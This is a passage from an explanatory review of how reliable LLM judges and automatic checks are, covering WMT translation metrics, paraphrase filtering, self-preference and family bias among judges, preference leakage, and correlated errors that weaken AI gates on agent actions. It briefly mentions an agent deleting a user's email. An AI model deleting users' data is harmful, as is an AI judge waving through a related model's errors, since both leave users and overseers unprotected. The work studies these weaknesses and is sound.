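The exception is Egyptian Arabic, where raters gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 3.2 points and the judges put it first. The organizers combined the judges by rescaling each system's average score $x$ on each judge to

$$z=\frac{x-\text{median}}{\max-Q_{25}},$$

where the median, maximum and lower quartile $Q_{25}$ are taken over all systems, and then averaging $z$ over the five judges. The published scores show how the judges split. The three trained metrics put Shy-hunyuan-MT ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.45 to 0.80 on this scale. The LLM judges put Gemini ahead, but only by 0.15 and 0.33, so the trained metrics prevailed. Raters gave Gemini 60.6.

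The LLM judges would not have prevented the error on their own. GPT-4.1 gave Shy-hunyuan-MT's translations 75 out of 100, and Command A gave them 76. Both judges scored Shy-hunyuan-MT above IRB-MT, which raters gave 51.9.

The translations were probably in the wrong kind of Arabic. Kocmi and colleagues note that systems asked for Egyptian Arabic tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, and that quality estimation would likely miss this because its input usually doesn't specify the language the user wanted. The LLM judges gave high scores even though their prompt named the target language. The raters were unusually consistent on this pair, with a correlation of 0.96 on the texts that all of them rated, so disagreement among them can't explain the low score. If the translations were in the wrong kind of Arabic, most of the meaning may have survived, but they didn't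 meet an explicit part of the request.

Command A was also one of the translation systems in the contest, as was CommandA-WMT, an entry of the same size that appears to be a version tuned for translation. People rated both in eight language pairs. CommandA-WMT ranked higher in the automatic ranking for all eight, but people preferred it in only six. They scored it slightly lower than the ordinary model for Czech to German (85.6 against 86.8) and much lower for Egyptian Arabic (34.6 against 74.0). Because the two systems presumably share most of their training, the tuning is a likely cause, but the scores can't show whether a metric used in the tuning was responsible.

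The metrics' scores for individual translations also differed much more than their combined ranking suggests. For each metric, Kocmi and colleagues sorted the systems' translations of each paragraph by score into ten equal groups. In 24% of cases, the same translation fell in groups at least six apart, depending on the metric. A developer who uses one metric to accept or reject single outputs would therefore make many different decisions with another metric.

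### What the human ranking leaves open

The automatic scores also decided which systems people rated. In 2025 the organizers chose the eight highest-scoring systems from the open-weight track, then added the highest-scoring remaining systems until they had about 18 per language pair. For Egyptian Arabic, Command A ranked 15th of 37 on the automatic scores and was the last system included from outside that track. People then ranked it second among the machine systems. If the metrics had placed it slightly lower, people would not have rated it, and nobody would have known that the metrics underrated it. The contest is therefore much better at revealing systems that the metrics overrate than systems that they underrate.

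Human ratings also contain errors. In the Serbian contest, some raters marked every word of a translation as wrong because it was in the Latin alphabet instead of the Cyrillic one, and gave such translations scores ranging from 10 to 90. Systems that translated well but used the wrong alphabet may have ranked too low.

The ranking can also change with the raters and the rating method. In the official 2025 results for English to Japanese, the human translation came first, with 89.2 points to Gemini's 85.8. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators rate 97 passages from the same contest in four ways, showing one to four translations at a time. Gemini and a system called Algharb beat the human translation in all four. A difference of a few points between a metric's favorite and the raters' favorite is therefore weak evidence that the metric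 is wrong, but the difference in the Egyptian Arabic result is much larger.

### Changes for 2026

WMT (2026) planned to remove the automatic selection. People would rate every entry except obviously broken ones, and the organizers would not publish a preliminary ranking based on metrics. WMT (2026) told entrants in a related task that, to make this feasible, it would sample weaker systems less and less as ratings came in. The subtitle of the 2026 findings paper, *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale*, refers to both this sampling and the new way of rating. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) cited that paper as forthcoming in August.

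In contrastive rating, people see several translations of the same text side by side, mark the errors in each, and score each from 0 to 100. In Zouhar and colleagues' trial, showing three translations at once cut the time per passage from 78 to 54 seconds. The average difference between two raters' scores for the same translation fell from 20 points to 17. A translation scored slightly lower when a better one was on the screen, but this hardly affected the final ranking.

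The 2026 contest also came closer to testing whether a system preserves a user's intent. Each text came with further instructions, which could specify a formal tone, a glossary or a file format such as JSON. Failure to follow them counted as a translation error. A metric that compares only the source and the translation can't detect that a system ignored the requested glossary.

Entrants began to use LLM judges as earlier entrants had used COMET. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, had a model produce a series of refined translations of each passage. LLM judges then compared the translations in pairs, and the team submitted the one with the most wins. In the team's tests on 2025 data, this worked clearly better than scoring each candidate separately. If the organizers ranked such entries with similar LLM judges, they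 might repeat the problem of 2024.

*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) shows how hard it is to interpret an LLM judge's ranking without human scores. FACET, an LLM judge, gave human-corrected machine translations the best average rank, 1.3, while translations people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. The corrected versions may be more polished, or the judge may prefer text that stays close to the source's structure, as corrected machine output tends to do. According to the paper, only human judgments can distinguish between these explanations.

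The answer also matters for metrics that need a reference. WMT (2026) planned to use machine translations as references, either corrected or automatically chosen and reviewed. A metric that compares outputs with such a reference may favor the system that produced the original draft.

### Paraphrases checked by one developer's models

Researchers who study how wording affects language models often need thousands of paraphrases, too many for people to check. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini both to write paraphrases of test questions and to judge whether each asked for exactly the same thing as the original. It also required an entailment model from Facebook to find entailment in both directions, with a threshold of 0.75.

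People checked about 1,250 pairs. They agreed with the pipeline on 92.4% of pairs from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on 94.6% to 98.0% from three other benchmarks. The pipeline had apparently accepted the checked pairs, so the 2% to 8% disagreement estimates the accepted-error rate. The false-acceptance rate is unknown because it depends on how many wrong paraphrases the pipeline rejected.

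The pipeline kept an average of 8.44 paraphrases per GSM8K question. Requiring approval from a second OpenAI judge reduced that to 7.30 with GPT-5 and 4.37 with GPT-5.4-mini. If 7.6% of the original paraphrases were wrong, about 0.6 per question should have been removed, but GPT-5.4-mini removed about four, so most of the ones it removed were probably fine.

The stricter checks also affected one of the study's main measures, the share of questions on which a model's result for the original wording differs from its usual result across the paraphrases. On GSM8K, this share fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 when GPT-5 also had to approve the paraphrases, and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. For the much weaker GPT-3.5, it stayed near 12.7%. The overall pattern holds under stricter filtering, as Faghih and colleagues conclude, but for the strongest models, a third to a half of the apparent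 sensitivity to wording may have come from paraphrases that changed the question. GPT-5 may also have removed valid paraphrases that were harder to understand, which would lower the figures too.

In their follow-up, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih and colleagues kept GPT-4.1-mini as the writer but used GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini as judges. This avoids having a model approve its own work, although all three models come from OpenAI. For SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, the paper reports the same human agreement and the same numbers of checked pairs as the earlier study, so these figures may describe the old judge. The human check covered three of the six benchmarks and left out the one on tool calls, which most resembles an agent acting on a user's request. Each pair received only one human judgment, so the study can't measure how often people would disagree.

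### Checks on deployed agents

A product that lets an agent act on a user's accounts can compare each proposed action with the request before carrying it out. Users will notice when this check wrongly blocks an action, and may complain, but the log records a missed error as an ordinary approval.

The number of rejections is weak evidence of whether a check works. The useless similarity gate that Frias audited would reject little or nothing in ordinary use, but so would a good check on an agent that rarely made mistakes.

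Incident reports don't give a miss rate either, because they cover only errors that someone noticed. Summer Yue saw OpenClaw deleting her email and could stop it. If it had deleted only three old messages, she might not have noticed or reported it.

To measure misses, a developer has to label a random sample of the actions that the check accepted, which can take a lot of work. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are wrong, and the check accepts 15 of the wrong ones and blocks 0.5% of the right ones. The 15 errors are then among about 9,870 accepted actions. A reviewer who labels 500 of these at random has almost an even chance of finding no errors, and would need to label about 6,600 to find ten on average. Focusing on actions that the check accepted with low confidence would find some errors sooner, but would rarely find those it accepted with high confidence.

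## Experiments on whether judges favour related models

In Faghih and colleagues' first study, GPT-4.1-mini approved its own paraphrases. A model judging its own outputs might pass some that an unrelated judge would reject, but its approval rate alone can't show this. If a judge passes 95% of its own model's outputs and 85% of another's, it may be biased, or its own model's outputs may be better.

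Researchers call a judge's tendency to overrate its own outputs *self-preference*. Family preference extends this to other models of the same family.

### Separating favoritism from quality

One remedy is to hold the output fixed and change the judge. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) did this with four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 general prompts, a judge from each family compared the answers from every pair of families in both orders, which gave 9,312 verdicts. No judge evaluated its own answers, so any favouritism was towards related models.

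Let $P(j,c)$ be the share of comparisons involving family $c$ that judge $j$ awards to it. Awuni and colleagues split this into

$$P(j,c)=\tfrac12+b_c+\gamma_{jc},$$

where $b_c$ reflects how good the whole panel finds family $c$, and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the extra support from judge $j$. The obvious test compares a judge's support for its own family $f$ with its support for the other three. That difference equals $\tfrac43(b_f+\gamma_{ff})$, so a family that writes well makes its judge look biased. Comparing the four judges' support for the same family gives $\tfrac43\gamma_{ff}$, and quality cancels out.

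The two tests give very different results for Qwen and Yi. Qwen looks strongly biased and Yi neutral when each judge's win rate for its own family is compared with its average for the other families. Under the Qwen judge, Qwen won 62.0% of its comparisons and the others won 46.0%, while under the Yi judge, Yi won 49.7% and the others 50.1%. The bias is equal when each family's win rate under its own judge is compared with its rate under the other three judges. Those judges gave Qwen 54.4% and Yi 42.1%, so both families did 7.6 points better under their own judge. The difference was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama.

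These lifts somewhat overstate each judge's own favoritism. When the other three judges favor their relatives, they also score Llama lower, so even a neutral Llama judge would appear to favor Llama. If each judge's extra support comes equally from the other three families, the Llama judge's own boost is about 1 point, and the other judges' boosts are 6 to 7 points.

The design can also understate favouritism, because it counts a pair as a tie if the judge reverses its verdict when the order of the answers changes. This happened in 55.4% of pairs. Among pairs with stable verdicts, the average lift was 21.1 points, compared with 6.7 across all pairs, although that subset is not representative.

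A judge's preference for related models might still reflect real quality that unrelated judges fail to detect. To check, Awuni and colleagues had human annotators label 400 pairs without knowing which models wrote them. Two annotators agreed on 266 of the pairs. Adding the annotators' labels to the statistical model barely changed the family effect, but their agreement was only moderate, so the labels could have missed smaller differences in quality.

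*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known answers to check more directly whether models prefer their own answers because those answers are better. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, and much of this preference was justified. Judges still sometimes chose their own wrong answer, particularly on questions they were bad at answering. Longer reasoning before the verdict made this less common.

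### Students trained on a judge's data

A model can also learn its judge's preferences from training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They then trained copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The three large models judged the trained copies against each other on two standard benchmarks.

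Let $W(i,j)$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$, and let $A_i$ be the average of $W(i,i)$ and $W(i,j)$. For two models $i$ and $j$, the leakage score is

$$\frac12\left[\frac{W(i,i)-A_i}{A_i}+\frac{W(j,j)-A_j}{A_j}\right],$$

where $A_j$ is the corresponding average for the other student. If each judge gives its own student 62% of wins and the other judge gives that student 38%, the score is 24%. This is about what Li and colleagues found when GPT-4o and Gemini judged their own Mistral students. They then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that produced the training data:

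| Relation | Set-up | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the data and judged | 23.6% |
| Inheritance | Models trained on the judges' outputs wrote the data | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro judged | 2.8% |

The decline in the last two rows may partly reflect the judges' ability. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro were weaker models, and a judge that chooses almost at random picks each student about 50% of the time, which produces a score near zero.

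Even judges that had written the training data did not always favor their students. Between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the score was −0.1% for Mistral students and 1.7% for Qwen students. All the large scores, from 16.4% to 27.9%, came from pairs that included Gemini. Because one student's win is the other's loss, we can't tell from the score which of the two judges is responsible for it. Gemini may have had unusual preferences that its students learned, while GPT-4o and Llama had largely similar preferences to each other.

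The training method made a large difference. Ordinary fine-tuning on a model's answers produced the 23.6% score, training on the model's preferences between answers produced 5.2%, and showing the student a few examples in its prompt produced −2.7%. When Li and colleagues mixed the data with text from people or other models, the score fell roughly in proportion, with no safe threshold.

Another experiment used comparisons that people had already labelled, in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs. The judge's rate of wrongly preferring that model's answer was 17.8 points higher than its rate of wrongly preferring the other answer. Changing the judge's instructions did not help, but adjusting its scores with a separate calibration set reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

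Choosing a judge from a different model family therefore gives only limited protection. A developer might, for example, fine-tune Mistral on GPT-4o's answers and then use GPT-4o as the judge. In most of the experiments, this kind of arrangement inflated the fine-tuned model's scores.

### Medical answers and checklists

The largest preferences among recent models come from a study of medical questions. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) used 620 questions from practicing US physicians. Two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered every question. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote which.

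The study compared the rank each model gave its own answers with the average rank the other seven judges gave them. All eight models ranked their own answers higher on average than the other judges did. The mean difference was 1.22 places, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Judges also placed the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes each judge's own answer, so by itself it can't isolate a preference for relatives. The two averages together allow a rough separation. Let $a$ be the number of places by which a judge raises its own answer, and $s$ the number by which it raises its relative's answer, both compared with judges from other families. If the family average weights both equally, then

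$$\frac{a+s}{2}=1.27\qquad\text{and}\qquad a-\frac{s}{7}=1.22,$$

because one of the seven other judges is the relative. The solution is $a\approx1.4$ and $s\approx1.2$. On this estimate, judges favored their relatives' answers nearly as much as their own.

Whether a judge appears to favour its own answers depends on the measure. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than other judges did, yet gave them scores 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale, perhaps because it grades strictly in general. Win rates are misleading for the reason Awuni and colleagues identified. Qwen 3.8 27B preferred its own answer in only 18.8% of comparisons, but the other judges rated its answers even lower.

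The study shows that related and unrelated judges disagree, but it does not show which are right, because physicians have not finished reviewing the answers. In a second experiment with simulated consultations, judges favoured their own model by 0.53 to 0.62 places, about half as much as in the first.

Giving judges a checklist may reduce their preference for some models without removing it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) used HealthBench, in which judges check answers to health questions against specific criteria. Gemma judges tended to overrate other Gemma models, and Gemma-4B overrated itself by nearly 11 points. Llama judges showed no strong preference for their own answers or those of related models.

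Judges that can read images show a similarly uneven pattern. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), the judge favoured the related model in 9 of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models.

### Studies that found no preference, or the reverse

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, found no preference for related models when judges scored health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Three models answered each question, and two of them, Sarvam-M and Qwen3, also served as judges. The researchers measured how far a judge scored a related model's answer above its own average for that question, then subtracted the corresponding figures for human raters and for the other judges. The remaining gap was at most 0.035 standard deviations. In a permutation test, more than half of the random shuffles of the data produced a gap at least as large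 as the real one.

This is good evidence against a large effect in that setting, but it covers only two model families, and the judges' scores barely correlated with human scores (0.09 on average). The judges also scored each answer separately, which may hide small preferences that a forced choice would reveal.

A study of feedback on short stories gave mixed results. Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, compared each judge's verdicts on its own family's writers with the other judges' verdicts on the same writers. They used the same large Gemma, Llama and Qwen models as Awuni and colleagues, which makes the results easy to compare. Each figure is the extra support for the judge's own family, in percentage points:

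| Judge | General prompts (Awuni and colleagues) | Story feedback (Stahl and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | +3.4 | +2.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | +7.6 | −2.8 |

The Qwen judge was harsher on its relatives than the other judges were. The story study gives no margins of error for these figures, so −2.8 may not differ reliably from zero, but it is clearly unlike +7.6. Part of the difference may arise because many of the story-feedback models had gone through reinforcement learning, which could have made them less like their relatives. Whatever the cause, a developer can't measure a judge's family preference on one task and assume it holds for others.

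Judges can also be biased against their own answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers of equal quality and measured how often each judge chose its own answer in both orders. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured the other model's, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%.

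Two answers counted as "equal quality" if their average scores from two LLM judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, differed by no more than 0.25 points out of 10. The two judges' scores for the same answer typically differed by more than that, so many pairs were probably unequal. The baseline, which comes from pairs of other models' answers, corrects for judges that favour an answer because of the order of presentation, but not for a judge that favours a style it also writes in.

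Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in writing style by having ten models choose 20 story ideas each from a fixed list of 200. Each model did this 30 times. All ten then scored the 300 selections without knowing which model had made them. Seven models scored their own selections higher on average than those of the other models. After correction for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's selections, the judges' average preference for their own selections was 0.18 points on a seven-point scale.

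That remaining preference depended on two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. Without them, it was 0.003 points. Excluding inconvenient judges can be questionable, but a second analysis that kept all ten and let the effect vary between them also found no significant preference on average.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) question whether earlier studies measured self-preference, because a judge that can't solve a problem may choose a wrong answer no matter who wrote it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, they took questions that a judge had failed and compared its votes on its own answers with its votes on another model's answers. Only 51% of the examples from earlier studies remained statistically significant in this comparison.

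It is less clear how much of the total effect those examples account for. The abstract appears to attribute 89.6% of measured self-preference to them, which would mean most of it remains. Chae and colleagues instead cite the study as attributing almost 90% to judges' difficulty in assessing the answers.

### Telling the judge who wrote the text

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges that a selection was "your own selection" or that it came from "another language model". Half of these labels were false. The judges had given the paired selections nearly equal scores in the blind test.

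Judges scored selections 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale when the selections were labelled as their own than when they were labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. All ten judges showed this effect. Compared with the blind test, six of them gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to selections labelled as another model's.

The effect was smaller for research proposals, about 0.2 points out of 10 on the overall score. The "own" label raised novelty scores but slightly lowered feasibility scores.

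Ansari and colleagues found almost the opposite when they showed judges the name of the model behind each medical answer. The judges' preference for their own answers fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on the same 200 questions. The label may explain the difference, because "your own" directly identifies the judge as the writer, whereas a model may not connect a product name such as "GPT-5.6 Terra" with itself. The tasks also differed. Chae and colleagues' judges scored one selection at a time, while the medical judges ranked eight answers against each other, which may leave less room for a label to change the result.

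Hiding the writer's identity is easy and prevents the effect that Chae and colleagues found, but most of the preference found in the medical study would remain. A system that has a model revise its own work often reveals the writer anyway, because the earlier draft is in the same conversation.

### Recognition, familiarity and shared standards

One proposed cause is that judges recognize their own text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models that were better at recognizing their own text also preferred it more strongly. Recognition can't easily explain preference leakage, because the judges in Li and colleagues' experiments did no better than chance at identifying their students' answers. However, a small classifier trained for the purpose assigned 82.4% of the answers to the right student, so the answers did carry detectable traces of their origin.

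Another explanation is that judges may favor text they can easily predict. Awuni and colleagues recorded the probability that each judge assigned to the tokens of each answer. On average, judges assigned about twice as much probability to each token of a related model's answer as to each token of an unrelated model's answer. When the researchers added this measure to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61% but remained significant. This reduction does not prove that predictability causes the preference, because good answers may also be easier for a judge to predict.

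Li and colleagues tried to change familiarity directly by having another model rewrite the students' answers. For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when the rewriting removed the original style, and to 9.8% when it removed the original formatting. For students of Llama and Gemini, it fell only from 18.8% to about 14.5% in each case. The rewriter, a small model called Qwen3-8B, was supposed to leave the content intact. If it sometimes changed the content, part of the reduction is not due to style.

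The story selections are evidence against a simple version of this explanation. Each model had characteristic choices, and 50.7% of the time a program could identify which of the ten models had made a selection. But the judges showed no clear preference for their own choices. Familiar wording may matter more than familiar ideas, or the pattern in 20 story ideas may have been too weak to affect the judges.

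Related models may also share standards. If one family's training rewards long and cautious medical answers, its models will write such answers, and those acting as judges will rate them highly even without recognizing who wrote them. The medical results are compatible with this. When Ansari and colleagues removed the five scoring criteria and asked only for an overall ranking, the preference was 1.26 places, about the same as before. The judges apparently applied standards of their own that favored their own models.

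To separate familiarity from shared standards, researchers would have to change how predictable a text is without changing its quality, as Awuni and colleagues suggest. The distinction matters because rewriting an output in a neutral style might remove a bias towards familiar wording, but not one that comes from the judge and the writer having the same standards for a good answer.

### General quality and faithfulness to a request

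Almost all of these experiments had judges choose the better answer or rate how good an answer was. None had models from several families rewrite users' requests and then measured whether judges were more likely to accept a rewrite that changed the meaning when it came from a related model.

The closest evidence suggests that favoritism may be weaker when judges check whether a model preserved the user's intent. On HealthBench, judges showed comparatively little self-preference on the criteria about following instructions. Li and colleagues found the least leakage on mathematical and other questions with a definite answer, and more on writing and programming. Whether a summary kept the words "wait for my approval" is closer to a factual question than a matter of taste. Whether a dropped detail mattered is less clear-cut, so a related judge would have more room to be lenient.

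*CAREBench* (2026) tests something closer to a gate's decision, because its judges decide whether a response to a child-safety prompt is unacceptable. After correcting for each judge's strictness and each model's failure rate, the study found that judges were modestly less likely to reject responses from models in their own family.

Even modest leniency towards related models would let more errors through a gate. If a related judge accepted 20% of wrong outputs, instead of the 15% in the earlier example, the accepted-error rate would rise from 3.8% to 5%. The preferences reported in this section don't measure the actual increase, because a judge that ranks a relative's answer one place higher might still reject every output that changed the request. A judge with no preference for its relatives can also approve their mistakes if it misreads the request in the same way.

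## Measurements of errors that models share

If the writer and the judge both take "biweekly" to mean twice a week, the judge will approve a command that cancels the wrong calls. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studies the simplest version of this problem, in which two models judge the same fixed list of claims. It defines *false agreement* as both models accepting the same false claim.

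### Two error rates and their overlap

Take only the false claims. Let $E_1$ be 1 when the first model accepts a claim and 0 when it rejects it, and let $E_2$ be the same for the second model. Their averages are the two error rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$. The product $E_1E_2$ is 1 only when both models are wrong, so its average is the false-agreement rate, $FA$. The covariance of the two errors is therefore $FA-p_1p_2$, and the correlation $\rho$ is that covariance divided by the two standard deviations. Rearranging gives

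$$FA=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)} .$$

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The second is the extra overlap that arises because the models tend to fail on the same claims. Whatever the correlation, the overlap can't exceed the smaller error rate, and two error rates that add up to more than 100% have to overlap:

$$\max(0,\;p_1+p_2-1)\;\le\;FA\;\le\;\min(p_1,p_2) .$$

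Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims are accepted by both. At worst, the first model accepts every false claim that the second accepts, and the shared errors rise to 5% of false claims, ten times as many. The correlation between their errors is then 0.69, the highest these error rates allow. With a correlation of 0.3, both models accept the same false claim about 2.5% of the time.

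The same arithmetic applies to a writer that misreads 10% of requests and a judge that misreads 5%, if each request has only one plausible misreading. If their errors are independent, the judge accepts 5% of the writer's wrong outputs. In the worst case, the writer also misreads every request the judge misreads, and the judge accepts 50%. The judge reads 95% of requests correctly in both cases, so testing it alone can't distinguish them.

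### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, all versions run on each input, and the system uses the majority output. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed. Some engineers also proposed testing software by running two versions and treating the output as correct whenever they agreed, which saved the work of finding the right answer. These methods all depended on separately written programs failing independently.

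In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

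Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed at once. When asked which parts had been hardest, the programmers gave similar answers.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why this could happen. Let $d(x)$ be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input $x$. If two programmers are chosen at random, the chance that both programs fail on a random input is

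$$\mathbb E\left[d(x)^2\right]=\left(\mathbb E[d(x)]\right)^2+\mathrm{Var}(d(x)) .$$

Suppose one input in ten is hard, half of all programmers get each hard input wrong, and nobody fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 5% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.25% of inputs, but they actually do so on 2.5%, because both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs. This gap disappears only if every input is equally hard. The programmers in this example never talk to each other and need no common training, so choosing an unrelated model as the judge doesn't guarantee independent errors either.

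The formula assumes that both programs come from the same population. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends it to programs developed by different methods and shows that this diversity makes simultaneous failures less likely. If the two methods have difficulties $d_A$ and $d_B$, the covariance between them replaces the variance in the formula. This covariance can be negative if inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. However, after analyzing the faults in the 27 programs, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to prevent shared failures.

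### The same experiment with AI programmers

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to 23 models in five coding tools and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test. At least two programs failed on the same test in 429 of a million new tests, compared with 115 expected if their errors were independent.

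Changing the tool made little difference. Among pairs of failing programs, 65% failed on exactly the same inputs when both came from the same tool, and 55% did when they came from different tools. Most of these failures occurred because the specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle can contain them.

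Ron and colleagues also tested majority voting on every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which they call strong evidence that the method is useful. But one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Without that program, the average drops to about 173, so voting mainly protected against one bad program. It helped less with the shared mistake, because a vote fails whenever two of the three programs make it. About 44% of single programs failed at least once, compared with 32% of groups.

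### Wrong answers in common

Language models also tend to choose the same wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On Helm, which covered 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, while random choices among the wrong options would match 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

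In a regression, this agreement on Hugging Face was 6.6 percentage points higher when two models had the same developer and 7.6 points higher when they had the same base architecture. It was about 5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Helm, having the same developer added only 2.2 points, while the same increase in accuracy added 13.5. Models with the same developer or architecture therefore tend to share more errors, but two accurate models from different companies can share more than two weak ones from the same company.

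Some of the agreement between accurate models may be harmless. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will agree on the right one, and their agreement will count as a shared error in the study. A question may also have one wrong option that tempts almost everyone, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory would suggest.

That explanation is harder to apply to Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. A developer who used one to check the other would have had almost no check.

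Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the effect on judges' scores. Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity, because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. Their measure corrects for this:

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}} .$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that the two models pick the same option if each answers at random according to its own probabilities, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the same chance for two independent models that are equally accurate.

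Nine judges then marked 39 models' free-text answers as right or wrong, without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them. After a correction for the models' real accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%. The study can't separate shared mistakes from favoritism toward a familiar style, which would also raise the scores of similar models.

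Kim and colleagues found a related pattern when they graded models against the answers of another model, the judge. This method overrated models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same family, because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. It underrated models stronger than the judge.

Both studies found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. False agreement can still become less common, because capable models also make fewer mistakes. If two models' error rates fall from 20% to 10% while the correlation between their errors rises from 0.3 to 0.5, false agreement falls from 8.8% to 5.5%. But the second model now shares 55% of the first model's errors, up from 44%, so it is a less effective check on the errors that remain.

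### Asking about a claim and its opposite

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J families. The claims came from five datasets covering simple facts, common misconceptions, reading comprehension, entailment and film reviews. This gave 498 combinations of model pair and dataset.

They obtained each model's verdict in two ways. One was the probability it assigned to answering "Yes" when asked whether the claim was true. The other was a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that learns to separate true claims from false ones using the model's internal activations. They used both mass-mean probes, which compare the average activations for true and false claims, and logistic probes, which use logistic regression.

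Many models answered "Yes" too readily, and pairs of them accepted 30.2% of the false claims together. When the researchers adjusted the threshold so that answers and mass-mean probes accepted equally many claims, false agreement was 13.3% for the answers and 9.1% for the probes. Almost all of the improvement came from accuracy, since the chance term of the formula fell from 9.3% to 5.4% while the correlation term fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The probes had the advantage of training on labelled claims, but disagreement between two probes still exposed only about 40% of the better one's errors.

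These figures require known answers, which a deployed system lacks. Gorbett and colleagues therefore pair each claim with its opposite, such as the claims that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. Exactly one is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models both accept both claims, they have certainly made the same mistake. The rate at which this happens is the *consistency floor*,

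$$CF=P(\text{both models accept both claims})\le FA .$$

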